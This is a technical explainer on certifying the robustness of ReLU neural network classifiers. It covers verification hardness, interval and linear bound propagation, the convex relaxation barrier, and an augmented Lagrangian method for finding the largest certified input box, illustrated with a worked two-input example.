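# Augmented Lagrangian methods for certifying neural network robustness

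## What has to be certified, and why the exact problem is relaxed

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest logit. Robustness certification is the attempt to prove that small changes to the input don't change this answer. The augmented Lagrangian method is a general technique for optimisation under constraints. For each violated constraint, it adds to the objective the violation times a weight (the multiplier, which it revises from round to round) and a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. Researchers have used it in certification for two purposes: to find the largest region around an input in which they can prove that the answer never changes, and to calculate how close the answer comes to changing within a given region.

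Researchers want proofs of robustness because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the network's answer. Early image classifiers were vulnerable to them, and newer models still are. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled several commercial vision-language models with subtly altered images.

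Most early defences were evaluated by testing them against attacks. In the best known, adversarial training, developers train the network on perturbed inputs, then attack it and count how often it fails. An attack that finds nothing is weak evidence of robustness, because a better search may succeed. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe a recurring pattern in which defences withstand the attacks of their day but later fail against stronger or merely better-tuned ones. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) distinguishes such empirical defences from certified ones, whose guarantee covers every perturbation within a stated region.

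A certificate is a checked proof that the predicted class is the same everywhere in a stated input region. Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK* that attacks overstate a network's robustness, since they may miss an adversarial example, while proof methods understate it, since they may be too weak to prove something true. A certificate also does not establish that the predicted class is correct. Brau and colleagues note that if a network is confidently wrong at some point, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong nearby. Researchers usually avoid this problem by writing the condition in terms of the true class, so that a point the network misclassifies can never pass.

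### The smallest margin in a region

The margin is the true class's logit minus a rival class's logit. The network predicts the true class wherever its margin against every rival is positive. Certifying a region therefore means minimising the margin over that region for each rival and checking that every minimum is positive.

For a ReLU network this minimisation has a definite form. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b, and applies ReLU to every entry, except that the last layer leaves the ReLU out. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, write the exact verification problem layer by layer. In slightly simplified notation, for a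 network of L layers, it is to minimise the margin over all inputs x in the region, subject to

- h(0) = x
- z(k) = W(k) h(k−1) + b(k), for k = 1, …, L
- h(k) = max(0, z(k)), for k = 1, …, L−1

where the entries of z(L) are the logits.

Take a network small enough to solve by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two classes, and the data point is (0, 0). The true class has the constant logit 2. The rival has the logit ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), which is 0 at the data point, so the margin there is 2. Now let x1 move by up to ε1 in either direction and x2 by up to ε2. Each ReLU is either off, contributing 0, or on, contributing its argument, and it always takes the larger of those two values. The rival's logit is therefore the largest of four expressions: 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, and the sum of the last two, 2·x1. Over the region these peak at 0, ε1 + ε2, ε1 + ε2 and 2·ε1. The rival can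 reach ε1 + max(ε1, ε2) and no more, so the worst margin is

2 − ε1 − max(ε1, ε2).

The worst input always has x1 = ε1. If ε2 is larger than ε1, x2 is also at one of its limits, and one of the ReLUs is off. Otherwise both ReLUs are on and x2 makes no difference.

### Why exact answers are expensive

Two ReLUs gave four cases, and k ReLUs give up to 2^k. A network with 300 ReLUs, which is tiny by current standards, can have about 10^90 cases. Each case is easy to solve on its own because the network is linear once every ReLU has a fixed setting. The smallest margin in that case can be found with a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

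There is probably no general way to avoid the large number of cases. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some permitted input leads to a specified output, such as a wrong answer. Their proof repaired flaws in an earlier one by Katz and colleagues. Certifying a region means establishing that no such input exists. If one does exist, the right list of on/off settings makes that quick to confirm. But an algorithm that always decided the question in polynomial time would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time, and few computer scientists expect such an algorithm to exist.

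Their hardness proof turns logical formulas into networks. In the problem 3-SAT one has to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each with three terms. ReLUs can compute the clauses easily enough if every input is 0 or 1. The difficulty is that a network's inputs vary continuously, and the gadget that Katz and colleagues had used to rule out the values in between did not do so. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

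max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Requiring it to be zero for every input forces the network back to true and false. This kind of encoding has since found a practical use. The annual competition for verification software, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on, includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas. Half the formulas are satisfiable and half are not, so the organisers know every right answer in advance and can catch a verifier with a bug.

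Restricting the network's depth or width does little to make exact verification easier. Sälzer and Lange found the problem hard already for networks with just one layer, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves the same for networks only four neurons wide. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) examined whether adding independent random noise to every parameter removes the hardness. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), it does not, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently.

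The problem also remains hard when the network has few inputs. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that enumerating the pieces is essentially the best possible method if the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time, holds. They also proved that approximating a network's largest output to within any constant factor is NP-hard.

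All of this concerns the worst case, and verification is easier in practice. Salman and colleagues report that Reluplex, the exact verifier that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, could take several hours on a single example for a network of 300 neurons. The 2026 competition gave entrants 116 seconds for each property of a set of networks of that size. Verifiers still run out of time on larger image classifiers, even on those trained specifically for certifiability. One of the competition's benchmarks uses six such networks. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 test cases and ran out of time on 2,994 of them, about 5 per cent. On the worst of the six networks, the share was 14 per cent. Verification tends to be slower still on normally trained networks. The exact solver that Salman and colleagues discuss took much longer on them than on networks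 trained with a certification method.

### Relaxation

The equations h = max(0, z) make the exact problem hard to solve. A relaxation replaces each one with inequalities that are easier to handle. These inequalities allow every state the network can be in, along with some it can't. Minimizing over this larger set can't give a higher value, so the relaxed minimum never exceeds the true worst margin.

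Here v is such a guaranteed lower bound on the margin over the region, minus a small constant δ that keeps the true class strictly ahead. If v ≥ 0 for every rival class, the region is safe. If v is negative for some rival class, the region may contain an adversarial example, or the bound may be loose. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of verifier sound, because any property it reports as true is true, but incomplete, because it returns "unknown" for some true properties.

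In the two-input network with ε1 = ε2 = 1 and δ = 0, the true worst margin is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which is just enough for the region to be safe. A crude relaxation treats the two ReLUs separately. Since x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 can each be as large as 2, it bounds the rival's logit by 4 and gives v = −2, so it cannot prove that the region is safe. The bound is loose because it lets x2 equal 1 in the first ReLU and −1 in the second, which no input can do.

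Tighter relaxations exist but require more computation. Li, Xie and Li note that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact verifier would certify. The loss from an efficient relaxation therefore has no general bound and has to be measured on real networks.

### A fixed region, or the largest one

One can ask either how low the margin goes within a given region or how large a region around a data point can be certified. If the region has a single adjustable size ε, a method for answering the first question can also answer the second by bisection, because the worst margin cannot rise as the region grows. Each step tests a size and halves the remaining range, keeping the larger sizes if the region is certified and the smaller ones if it is not. Brau and colleagues mention this use of an exact verifier.

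Bisection is no longer enough when the region's shape can vary as well as its size. The regions here are boxes, in which each input feature stays within its own interval around the data point. In a uniform box, every feature can move by up to the same distance ε in either direction. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, 2019) introduced non-uniform boxes, with a separate half-width εj for each feature j, because a network may tolerate large changes in some features and only tiny ones in others. *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2022) introduced asymmetric boxes, which have separate left and right limits for each feature. In the paper's example, a classifier takes a single input between 0 and 1 and changes its answer at 0.5. Around the point 0.3, the largest symmetric interval is 0.1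 to 0.5, because the boundary 0.2 to the right limits both sides, while the largest asymmetric interval is 0 to 0.5.

| Box | Free numbers for n features | Side length of feature j |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 2ε |
| Non-uniform | n | 2εj |
| Asymmetric | 2n | left limit + right limit |

Each type contains the one above it as a special case, so the best box of a more general type is at least as large, and finding it is at least as hard. A box around an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 half-widths, and a yes or no answer about one particular box doesn't show which of them to enlarge. The search needs a bound that is fast enough to evaluate repeatedly and that also indicates how v responds to each half-width. This is a reason to relax the problem even where an exact verifier could settle any single box.

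To compare boxes of different shapes one needs a measure of size, and the natural one is volume, the product of the side lengths. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher multiply the half-widths instead. For a symmetric box this differs from the volume by the constant factor 2^n, so the same box comes out largest. They then maximise the logarithm of the product, which is to say that they minimise

−(log ε1 + log ε2 + … + log εn)

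subject to the condition that the true class beats every rival by at least δ throughout the box. The logarithm increases whenever the volume does, so it changes nothing about which box wins. It does make the calculation manageable. With 784 half-widths of 0.03 each, the plain product is about 10^−1194, far below the smallest positive number that standard floating-point arithmetic can represent, while the sum of logarithms is an unremarkable −2,749. The negative logarithm is also convex, whereas the product of two half-widths is saddle-shaped. And its slope with respect to εj is −1/εj, so that the gain from widening a feature's interval is greatest where the interval is narrow. For an asymmetric box the sum of the left and right limits takes the place of εj. The convexity belongs to the objective alone, and the awkward part of the problem, the network, is all in the condition.

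The exact problem can be solved for the two-input network. A symmetric box is safe when ε1 + max(ε1, ε2) ≤ 2, which means that ε1 ≤ 1 and ε1 + ε2 ≤ 2. For a given ε1, the largest safe ε2 is 2 − ε1, which gives an area of 4·ε1·(2 − ε1). This area grows until ε1 reaches its limit of 1, so the largest safe symmetric box is ε = (1, 1), a square with sides of length 2 and an area of 4. The two logits tie at points on its edge, such as (1, 1), which is allowed because δ = 0. No sound method can certify a symmetric box of greater area around this data point.

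## Bounding the outputs as a function of the box

The exact worst margin is a short formula in the half-widths only for a network as small as the two-input one. For larger networks, one can still write a formula for the lower bound v, and a search for a large box then adjusts the half-widths in that formula. Two methods produce this formula with little computation. Interval propagation passes ranges of numbers from layer to layer, and linear relaxation passes linear expressions.

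### Interval propagation

Suppose that the outputs h of one layer lie between l and u, entry by entry. The next layer computes z = Wh + b. An entry of z is largest when every h with a positive weight sits at its upper limit and every h with a negative weight sits at its lower limit. Let W₊ be the matrix W with its negative entries set to zero, and W₋ the matrix W with its positive entries set to zero. Then

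- upper limit of z = W₊u + W₋l + b
- lower limit of z = W₊l + W₋u + b

ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so applying it to the bounds on z gives the bounds on ReLU(z). Repeating the two steps through the network gives bounds on the logits. Subtracting the rival's upper bound and δ from the true class's lower bound gives a valid v.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) instead describes each range by its centre μ and radius r. A layer turns the centre into Wμ + b and the radius into |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. This takes two matrix products per layer instead of four, so computing the whole bound takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice. The radius of input feature j is its half-width εj, so the radii of the first layer are |W(1)|ε.

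Some looseness in the output bounds is easy to avoid. Suppose the true class's logit is h + 1 and the rival's is h, with h anywhere between 0 and 3. The margin is always 1, but bounding the two logits separately gives a lower bound of 1 − 3 = −2. Gowal and colleagues merge the subtraction into the last layer and bound the margin directly, which gives 1. Liu and colleagues subtract separately computed bounds in their formulation, so they don't get this improvement.

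The looseness inside the network is harder to remove, because interval propagation discards the information about which inputs produced a number. In the two-input network, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both range from −(ε1 + ε2) to ε1 + ε2. Each ReLU can therefore reach ε1 + ε2, and with δ = 0

v = 2 − 2ε1 − 2ε2.

This is the earlier crude relaxation, which gave −2 for ε1 = ε2 = 1 because it allowed x2 to take opposite values in the two ReLUs.

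How tight the interval bound is depends on the network. On networks trained in the ordinary way, it is often too loose to be useful. Gowal and colleagues trained networks to do well on the bound itself, which made it tight. They tested their method on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It left 8.05 per cent of the test images without a proof of correct classification, compared with 19.32 per cent for the previous best method.

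### Two parallel lines

Linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs. Take a single ReLU whose argument z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the ReLU is always on and its output equals z, and if u ≤ 0 it is always off and its output is 0. Neither case needs any relaxation. The trouble comes from unstable ReLUs, those with l < 0 < u, whose graph bends at zero within the range. The straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u) lies above the bent graph, and a parallel line through the origin lies below it:

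a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ a·(z − l), with slope a = u/(u − l).

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin, a method based on this inequality. The vertical gap between the lines is g = −ul/(u − l) everywhere, so ReLU(z) = a·z + m, where m is an unknown number between 0 and g that accounts for all the non-linearity.

This makes it possible to substitute one layer into the next. With A for the diagonal matrix of slopes in the first hidden layer, the second layer's values are

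z(2) = W(2)·(A·z(1) + m(1)) + b(2), where z(1) = W(1)·(x + m(0)) + b(1).

Here m(0) is the displacement of the input from the data point, with each entry between −εj and εj. Multiplying out gives a constant plus a weighted sum of unknowns, each with its own known limits. A neuron's value is largest when every unknown with a positive coefficient is at its upper limit and every unknown with a negative coefficient is at its lower limit. Deeper layers work the same way. This method gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic because it adds up all the ways an input affects a neuron before computing the worst case, so opposite effects cancel.

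In the two-input network, both ReLUs have u = ε1 + ε2 and l = −u. The slope is ½ and the gap is (ε1 + ε2)/2. The upper lines add up to

½(x1 + x2) + ½(x1 − x2) + (ε1 + ε2) = x1 + ε1 + ε2.

The input x2 has dropped out, apart from its effect on the gaps. Since x1 is at most ε1, the rival's logit is at most 2ε1 + ε2, and

v = 2 − 2ε1 − ε2.

On small networks, Weng and colleagues' two algorithms certified radii within a factor of two to three of the exact ones and ran more than 10,000 times faster than the exact verifier Reluplex.

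### Keeping the better limit at each layer

Liu and colleagues run both methods side by side. Their Algorithm 1 takes the network, the data point and the vector of half-widths as input, and proceeds as follows.

1. Compute the limits of the first layer, W(1)x + b(1) ± |W(1)|ε. These are exact for each neuron taken singly.
2. From the current limits l and u, work out the slope and the gap of every ReLU in the layer.
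3. Compute interval limits for the next layer: W₊ReLU(l) + W₋ReLU(u) + b from below, and the same with l and u exchanged from above.
4. Compute linear limits for the next layer. Multiply the stored coefficients of all earlier unknowns by the slopes and then by W, add W itself as the coefficients of the newest unknowns, update the constant, and put each unknown at its worst limit.
5. For each neuron, keep the larger of the two lower limits and the smaller of the two upper limits.
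6. Go back to step 2 with these limits, and stop at the logits.

Step 5 is safe because both pairs of limits are true. It also helps further on, since narrower limits at one layer shrink the gaps at the next. (Anyone implementing the method should know that the printed Algorithm 1 leaves out the constant b in step 3. The paper's appendix, which lists interval propagation separately, includes it, and the limits are not valid without it.)

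Interval propagation takes far less computation than the linear limits. Let N be the number of layers, counting the input as one, and n the number of neurons in the widest layer. Interval propagation multiplies matrices by vectors and needs O(Nn²) operations, meaning that the number grows in proportion to Nn². The linear limits require multiplying matrices by matrices, at about n³ operations per product, and each layer needs more products than the one before, so the total is O(N²n³). The ratio between the two is Nn. For three hidden layers of 500 neurons, N is 5, so the linear limits take very roughly 2,500 times as many operations. Computing the interval limits as well therefore adds very little to the total.

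The interval limits are still useful, as the two-input network shows. Its rival logit is a sum of ReLUs, so it cannot be negative, and interval propagation gives a lower limit of 0. The lower lines give only −ε1, because they add up to x1. For the upper limit, the lines are tighter, giving 2ε1 + ε2 compared with 2ε1 + 2ε2 from intervals. Algorithm 1 returns the range from 0 to 2ε1 + ε2, which neither method finds alone. Only the upper limit affects this margin, because the logit belongs to the rival, but in a deeper network both limits of a hidden neuron affect the bounds on later layers.

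Liu and colleagues illustrate the same point with two toy networks. The first passes the difference of two inputs through a single ReLU. Interval bounds are exact for this network, while linear bounds allow negative outputs, which are impossible. The second adds ReLU(z) to ReLU(−z). Linear bounds are exact here, while the interval upper bound is twice the true maximum. In general, interval bounds treat each ReLU exactly but lose the dependencies between neurons, whereas linear bounds keep the dependencies but introduce error at every unstable ReLU. Wide layers favour linear bounds because more terms can cancel, while large boxes favour interval bounds because they widen the gap between each unstable ReLU and its linear bounds.

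### How the margin bound responds to each half-width

Searching over many half-widths at once requires the gradient of v with respect to ε, which measures how quickly the margin shrinks as each half-width grows.

Algorithm 1 consists of additions, multiplications, the quotient u/(u − l), and choices between two numbers, such as a ReLU or the better of two limits. The arithmetic operations have ordinary derivatives. A choice has the derivative of whichever number it selects, except where the two numbers are equal. There it has a kink, and one can use the slope from either side, which is why Liu and colleagues refer to a (sub)gradient.

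A half-width affects v by two routes. It sets how far the input itself can move, and it also widens the ranges of the hidden neurons, which shifts the lines. The second route passes through the slope, whose derivatives are

∂a/∂u = −l/(u − l)² and ∂a/∂l = u/(u − l)².

In the two-input network, l is always −u, so the slopes stay at ½, but the gaps grow with the box. The direct movement of x1 reduces the margin by 1 unit per unit of ε1 and does not depend on ε2. The two gaps together reduce the margin by a further 1 unit per unit of ε1 and 1 unit per unit of ε2. The gradient of v is therefore (−2, −1), which matches the formula 2 − 2ε1 − ε2.

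The second route is why Liu and colleagues insist on a closed formula for the slope, which exists for ReLU. For smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, CROWN, a 2018 relative of Fast-Lin, finds the slopes by numerical search, which doesn't provide their derivatives. With a formula, back-propagation, the standard method of computing gradients in neural networks, can carry the derivatives from the logits back to ε. The paper also lists a version that updates the derivatives layer by layer during the forward calculation, so it need not wait for Algorithm 1 to finish.

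Later methods instead tune the slope. Any line can serve as an upper bound if shifted high enough, and Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) use this in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* to improve v on a fixed box. They choose a slope, compute the shift that keeps the line above the function, and adjust the slope by gradient descent. Where the shift has no formula, as with the GELU function common in language models, they enclose the function once between piecewise linear curves and compute the shift from those. The bound is then valid for every slope tried during the tuning.

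Parallel lines also help a gradient search because the bound never jumps. CROWN uses the same upper line for ReLU but gives the lower line a slope of 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area. This usually gives tighter bounds, but it creates a discontinuity at u = −l, where the choice flips. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of ReLU(x + w) + 1 with x between −1 and 1, where CROWN's lower bound drops from 1 to 0 as w rises through zero. The paper proves that interval and parallel-line bounds are continuous in the network's weights. The proof depends on how the lines behave as l or u passes through zero, so it also applies when the half-widths move the limits. For parallel lines, the slope tends to 1 as l approaches zero and to 0 as u does, which matches the stable cases.

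A continuous function can still be hard to optimise. Jovanović and colleagues studied how the output bound changes as the first layer's weights move along a line. With intervals, the bound is piecewise linear. With parallel lines, it is a ratio of polynomials whose degree multiplies with each layer, and they estimate a degree of up to 60,000 for two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Such functions can have many local optima. They give this as the reason why training one network with the tighter parallel-line bound certified only 69.8 per cent of MNIST images, against 86.8 per cent with intervals. Although they studied training, the same quotients arise when searching for a box, because the half-widths enter the first layer linearly, just as its weights do. A gradient search over ε therefore has no guarantee of finding the largest box that the bound would certify.

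### The shape of the box depends on the bound

For the two-input network, we can find the largest certified boxes by hand. The interval bound requires 2ε1 + 2ε2 ≤ 2. Two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so 2ε1 = 2ε2 = 1. The linear bound requires 2ε1 + ε2 ≤ 2, so by the same rule 2ε1 = ε2 = 1.

| Bound | v | Largest certified box (ε1, ε2) | ε1·ε2 | True worst margin in that box |
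|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 2 − 2ε1 − 2ε2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Linear | 2 − 2ε1 − ε2 | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exact | 2 − ε1 − max(ε1, ε2) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The linear box has twice the area of the interval box but only half the area of the largest safe box. It is also twice as tall as it is wide, while the other two are squares. The largest safe box allows equal changes in both features, but the linear box alone could suggest that the network tolerates twice as much change in x2 as in x1. That ratio is correct when only one feature moves at a time, since x2 alone can move by 2 and x1 alone by 1. The linear box is narrow because the linear bound is too low by the smaller of the two half-widths, except when either half-width is zero and the bound is exact.

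This matters because Liu and colleagues use the half-widths to study decision boundaries, the surfaces on which a network's answer changes, and to measure how robust each feature is. They note that the bound gives only an envelope of the true boundary. The optimal box touches that envelope, and in the table neither relaxed box touches a point where the classes tie. A narrow interval for a pixel may mean that the network is sensitive to that pixel or that the relaxation is loose there. Distinguishing these cases would require recomputing the box with a tighter bound or running an exact verifier on a box widened in that feature.

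### The convex relaxation barrier

The tightest convex region that contains the graph of a single ReLU is a triangle. It has the same upper line as the parallel-line relaxation, but its lower limits are both h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. In 2019, Salman and colleagues showed that a family of methods, including interval propagation, Fast-Lin and CROWN, can do no better than the linear program that puts such a triangle around every ReLU. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They proved that it also applies to the dual bound obtained by attaching a multiplier to each ReLU equation and choosing the best multipliers. This bound equals the triangle bound, even though the ReLU equations are left exact.

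Experiments measured how much the barrier limits certification in practice by solving the linear programs exactly for every neuron, which took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. One MNIST network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained adversarially. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, an attack succeeded on 15.86 per cent of the test images. A fast relaxed method left 71.34 per cent uncertified, and the best possible triangle bound still left 61.59 per cent. An exact solver with an hour per problem reduced this to 34.37 per cent, so most of the images that the relaxation left uncertified and the attack failed on were in fact robust. On ten MNIST images, the triangle bound certified distances 1.5 to 5 times smaller than those at which the attack succeeded. For networks trained with a certification method, the factor was below 1.5.

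The linear bound for the two-input network already reaches the barrier. Maximising the rival's logit uses only the upper lines, and the triangle relaxation has the same upper lines, so it also gives 2 − 2ε1 − ε2. Therefore, no method in the family can certify a larger box than (0.5, 1).

The barrier applies to relaxations that look at each ReLU's argument as a single number z. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, passed it by relaxing the ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, over the ranges of all the inputs to that sum. For the box (1, 1) around the two-input network's data point, their construction includes the inequalities

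ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2 and ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2.

Both inequalities are easy to check because |x1| and |x2| are at most 1. Adding them gives 2 for every input, so v = 0, which certifies the largest safe box. The triangle could not produce these inequalities because they contain x2 on its own, and the triangle contains only the combination z.

A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many inequalities of this kind, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues give a procedure that finds the most useful one in time proportional to the number of inputs. On an MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons, the triangle linear program certified 201 of the first 1,000 test images, at about 50 seconds each. A fast propagation method that swapped in one new inequality per neuron certified 279, at about 9 seconds each, and it beat the triangle program on six of the seven networks tested. A slower version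 that added the inequalities to the linear program certified 429, well short of the 842 images on which an attack had failed.

Other methods overcome the barrier by splitting unstable ReLUs into their on and off cases and bounding each case separately, by constraining several neurons jointly, or by semidefinite relaxation, which replaces the ReLU equations with constraints on a matrix. The newest methods address one of the causes Salman and colleagues listed, which is that giving each neuron its own interval ignores which combinations of values can occur together. For ball-shaped regions, *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes each bound from the tilted shape that the previous layer makes of the region, as well as from the intervals. This raised verified accuracy on five image classifiers by 17 to 57.5 per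 cent over earlier methods.

Liu and colleagues designed the search for a large box to accept any v that is differentiable in the half-widths, so a tighter bound can replace Algorithm 1. A method that takes minutes per box is too slow for the search but fast enough to check the final answer.

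## Finding the largest certified box with multipliers and a penalty

Liu and colleagues look for the box with the largest sum of log half-widths among those with v ≥ 0 for every rival class. Gradient descent is the usual way to adjust hundreds of numbers at once, but it only lowers an objective and cannot enforce a separate condition. Minimizing −(log ε1 + … + log εn) alone would make the box grow forever, so the condition has to become part of the objective. Either a penalty or a multiplier can do this, but each has a serious drawback when used alone. The augmented Lagrangian method combines them.

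### A penalty alone

The quadratic penalty method adds the squared violation to the objective, multiplied by ρ/2, where ρ is the penalty coefficient. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, by Nocedal and Wright, credits the idea to Courant. For the two-input network and its linear bound, v = 2 − 2ε1 − ε2, one minimises

−log ε1 − log ε2 + (ρ/2)·min(0, v)².

The last term is zero for every certified box. With ρ = 10, the minimum is at ε ≈ (0.524, 1.048), where v ≈ −0.095. The largest box this bound can certify is (0.5, 1), so the penalised answer is slightly too large to certify.

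A larger ρ reduces the error but never removes it. At the minimum, the slope of the penalty must cancel the slope of the logarithms. The squared violation has zero slope where the violation is zero, so the minimum always lies slightly outside the certified boxes. In the example, v is about −1/ρ, which is −0.010 for ρ = 100 and −0.001 for ρ = 1,000.

Large values of ρ make the minimisation difficult. The objective changes sharply when the box moves across the boundary v = 0, but only gently when it moves along the boundary by widening one feature and narrowing the other. With ρ = 10, the objective curves about 37 times as strongly in its steepest direction as in its gentlest, and with ρ = 1,000 about 3,100 times, which makes the problem ill-conditioned. Gradient descent needs steps short enough for the steep direction, so it makes very slow progress in the gentle one, which determines the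 box's shape. According to Nocedal and Wright, quasi-Newton and conjugate gradient methods also perform poorly on such problems. Newton's method is less sensitive to the conditioning, but when ρ is large, the quadratic model it uses to choose each step is accurate only very close to the current point.

### A multiplier alone

The other approach adds the violation itself, times a multiplier λ, which gives the ordinary Lagrangian. For the two-input network it is

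−log ε1 − log ε2 + λ·(2 − 2ε1 − ε2).

Here λ is negative, so the objective rises as v falls. The minimum is at ε1 = −1/(2λ) and ε2 = −1/λ. With λ = −1, the minimum is exactly (0.5, 1), and the objective has no steep directions.

The difficulty is finding the right λ. One can guess λ, minimise, and then replace λ by λ + αv for some step size α. If the box is too large, v is negative, so λ becomes more negative and the next box is smaller. *Multiplier Methods* (Bertsekas, 1976) lists two disadvantages of this procedure. The multipliers converge only moderately fast, so the procedure usually needs many minimisations, and it makes sense only if the problem is convex near its solution.

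A small problem from Nocedal and Wright shows how multipliers can fail without convexity. The problem is to minimise −5·x1² + x2² subject to x1 = 1, and its solution is (1, 0), with the value −5. The Lagrangian adds λ·(x1 − 1), but −5·x1² outweighs this term when x1 is large. The Lagrangian therefore falls to minus infinity for every λ, so minimising it never gives the solution. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, describe this as a failure of strong duality, the property that the best choice of multipliers recovers the optimal value of the constrained problem.

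This problem doesn't arise in the two-input network because its v is linear in the half-widths. In deeper networks, v contains quotients of the half-widths and can curve upward or downward.

### The two together

Hestenes and Powell independently proposed using both terms, in papers published in 1969, and their technique became known as the method of multipliers. The economists Arrow and Solow had worked with the same function in 1958, using differential equations that adjusted the variables and multipliers simultaneously. To minimise f(x) subject to c(x) = 0, one holds λ and ρ fixed and minimises

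f(x) + λ·c(x) + (ρ/2)·c(x)².

Then one replaces λ by λ + ρ·c(x) and minimises again.

At the minimum just found, the gradient of f plus (λ + ρc) times the gradient of c is zero. At a solution of the constrained problem, the same equation holds with the correct multiplier in place of λ + ρc, so λ + ρc is a natural next estimate of that multiplier. This update also sets the step size to ρ.

In the problem with the solution (1, 0), the squared term makes the function curve upwards once ρ exceeds 10. With a pure penalty (ρ = 40 and λ = 0), the minimum is at x1 ≈ 1.333. The multiplier update then gives λ ≈ 13.3, and the next three minimisations give x1 ≈ 0.889, 1.037 and 0.988. The error shrinks to a third each time, although ρ never changes. Without the multiplier updates, every minimisation with ρ = 40 would give x1 ≈ 1.333.

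Nocedal and Wright state the general result. Suppose ρ is above some threshold, λ is close enough to its correct value, and the constrained problem meets certain smoothness and regularity conditions. Then the error in x is at most a constant times the error in λ, divided by ρ. The same bound holds for the error in the updated λ. The augmented Lagrangian method can therefore improve the answer by raising ρ or improving λ, whereas the penalty method can only raise ρ.

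Bertsekas compared the penalty and multiplier methods on a problem with two variables, starting from ρ = 0.1. When he doubled ρ after every minimisation, the penalty method needed 16 minimisations to get four digits right, while the multiplier method needed 7. When he increased ρ eightfold each time, the penalty method needed 6 and the multiplier method needed 4. He also reports that many computational studies had found that the multiplier method saved roughly 30 to 80 per cent of the computing time.

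Deng and colleagues explain that the squared term also gives the augmented Lagrangian strong duality, even in non-convex problems, provided one optimises ρ along with λ. This result assumes that one finds the global minimum in each round. Gradient descent is only sure to reach a point where the gradient is zero, so the theorem does not guarantee that a search will find the largest box.

### Turning the inequality into an equation

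The original method handled only equations, and certification needs the inequality v ≥ 0. Liu and colleagues convert it by adding a slack variable y for each rival class, which absorbs any surplus in the margin bound. Their relaxed problem is to minimise

−(log ε1 + … + log εn) over ε and y ≥ 0, subject to v(ε) = y.

Both v and y have one entry per rival, so a ten-class network has nine equations and nine multipliers. The augmented Lagrangian is the objective plus, for every rival, the term

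λ·(v − y) + (ρ/2)·(v − y)².

The slack variables look like an additional burden for the search, but they have a formula. For a fixed box, each term is a parabola in y. Its derivative is −λ − ρ(v − y), which is zero at y = v + λ/ρ. If that value is negative, the lowest permitted point is y = 0. Hence

y = max(0, v + λ/ρ).

Substituting this gives v − y = min(v, −λ/ρ). The standard update λ ← λ + ρ(v − y) then becomes

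λ ← min(0, λ + ρv),

so y disappears from the calculation altogether. Bertsekas, who credits the extension to inequalities to Rockafellar, makes the same elimination with squared variables in place of y ≥ 0, and notes that the extra variables cost nothing computationally.

With y removed, the term for each rival is

(min(0, λ + ρv)² − λ²) / (2ρ).

Apart from the constant λ²/(2ρ), this is what *Practical Augmented Lagrangian Methods* calls the Powell-Hestenes-Rockafellar form, with the signs reversed because it writes inequalities as g ≤ 0. When λ = 0, the quadratic penalty begins at v = 0. When λ is negative, it begins at v = −λ/ρ, while the box is still certified. Its slope at v = 0 is then λ, which can cancel the slope of the logarithms without any violation.

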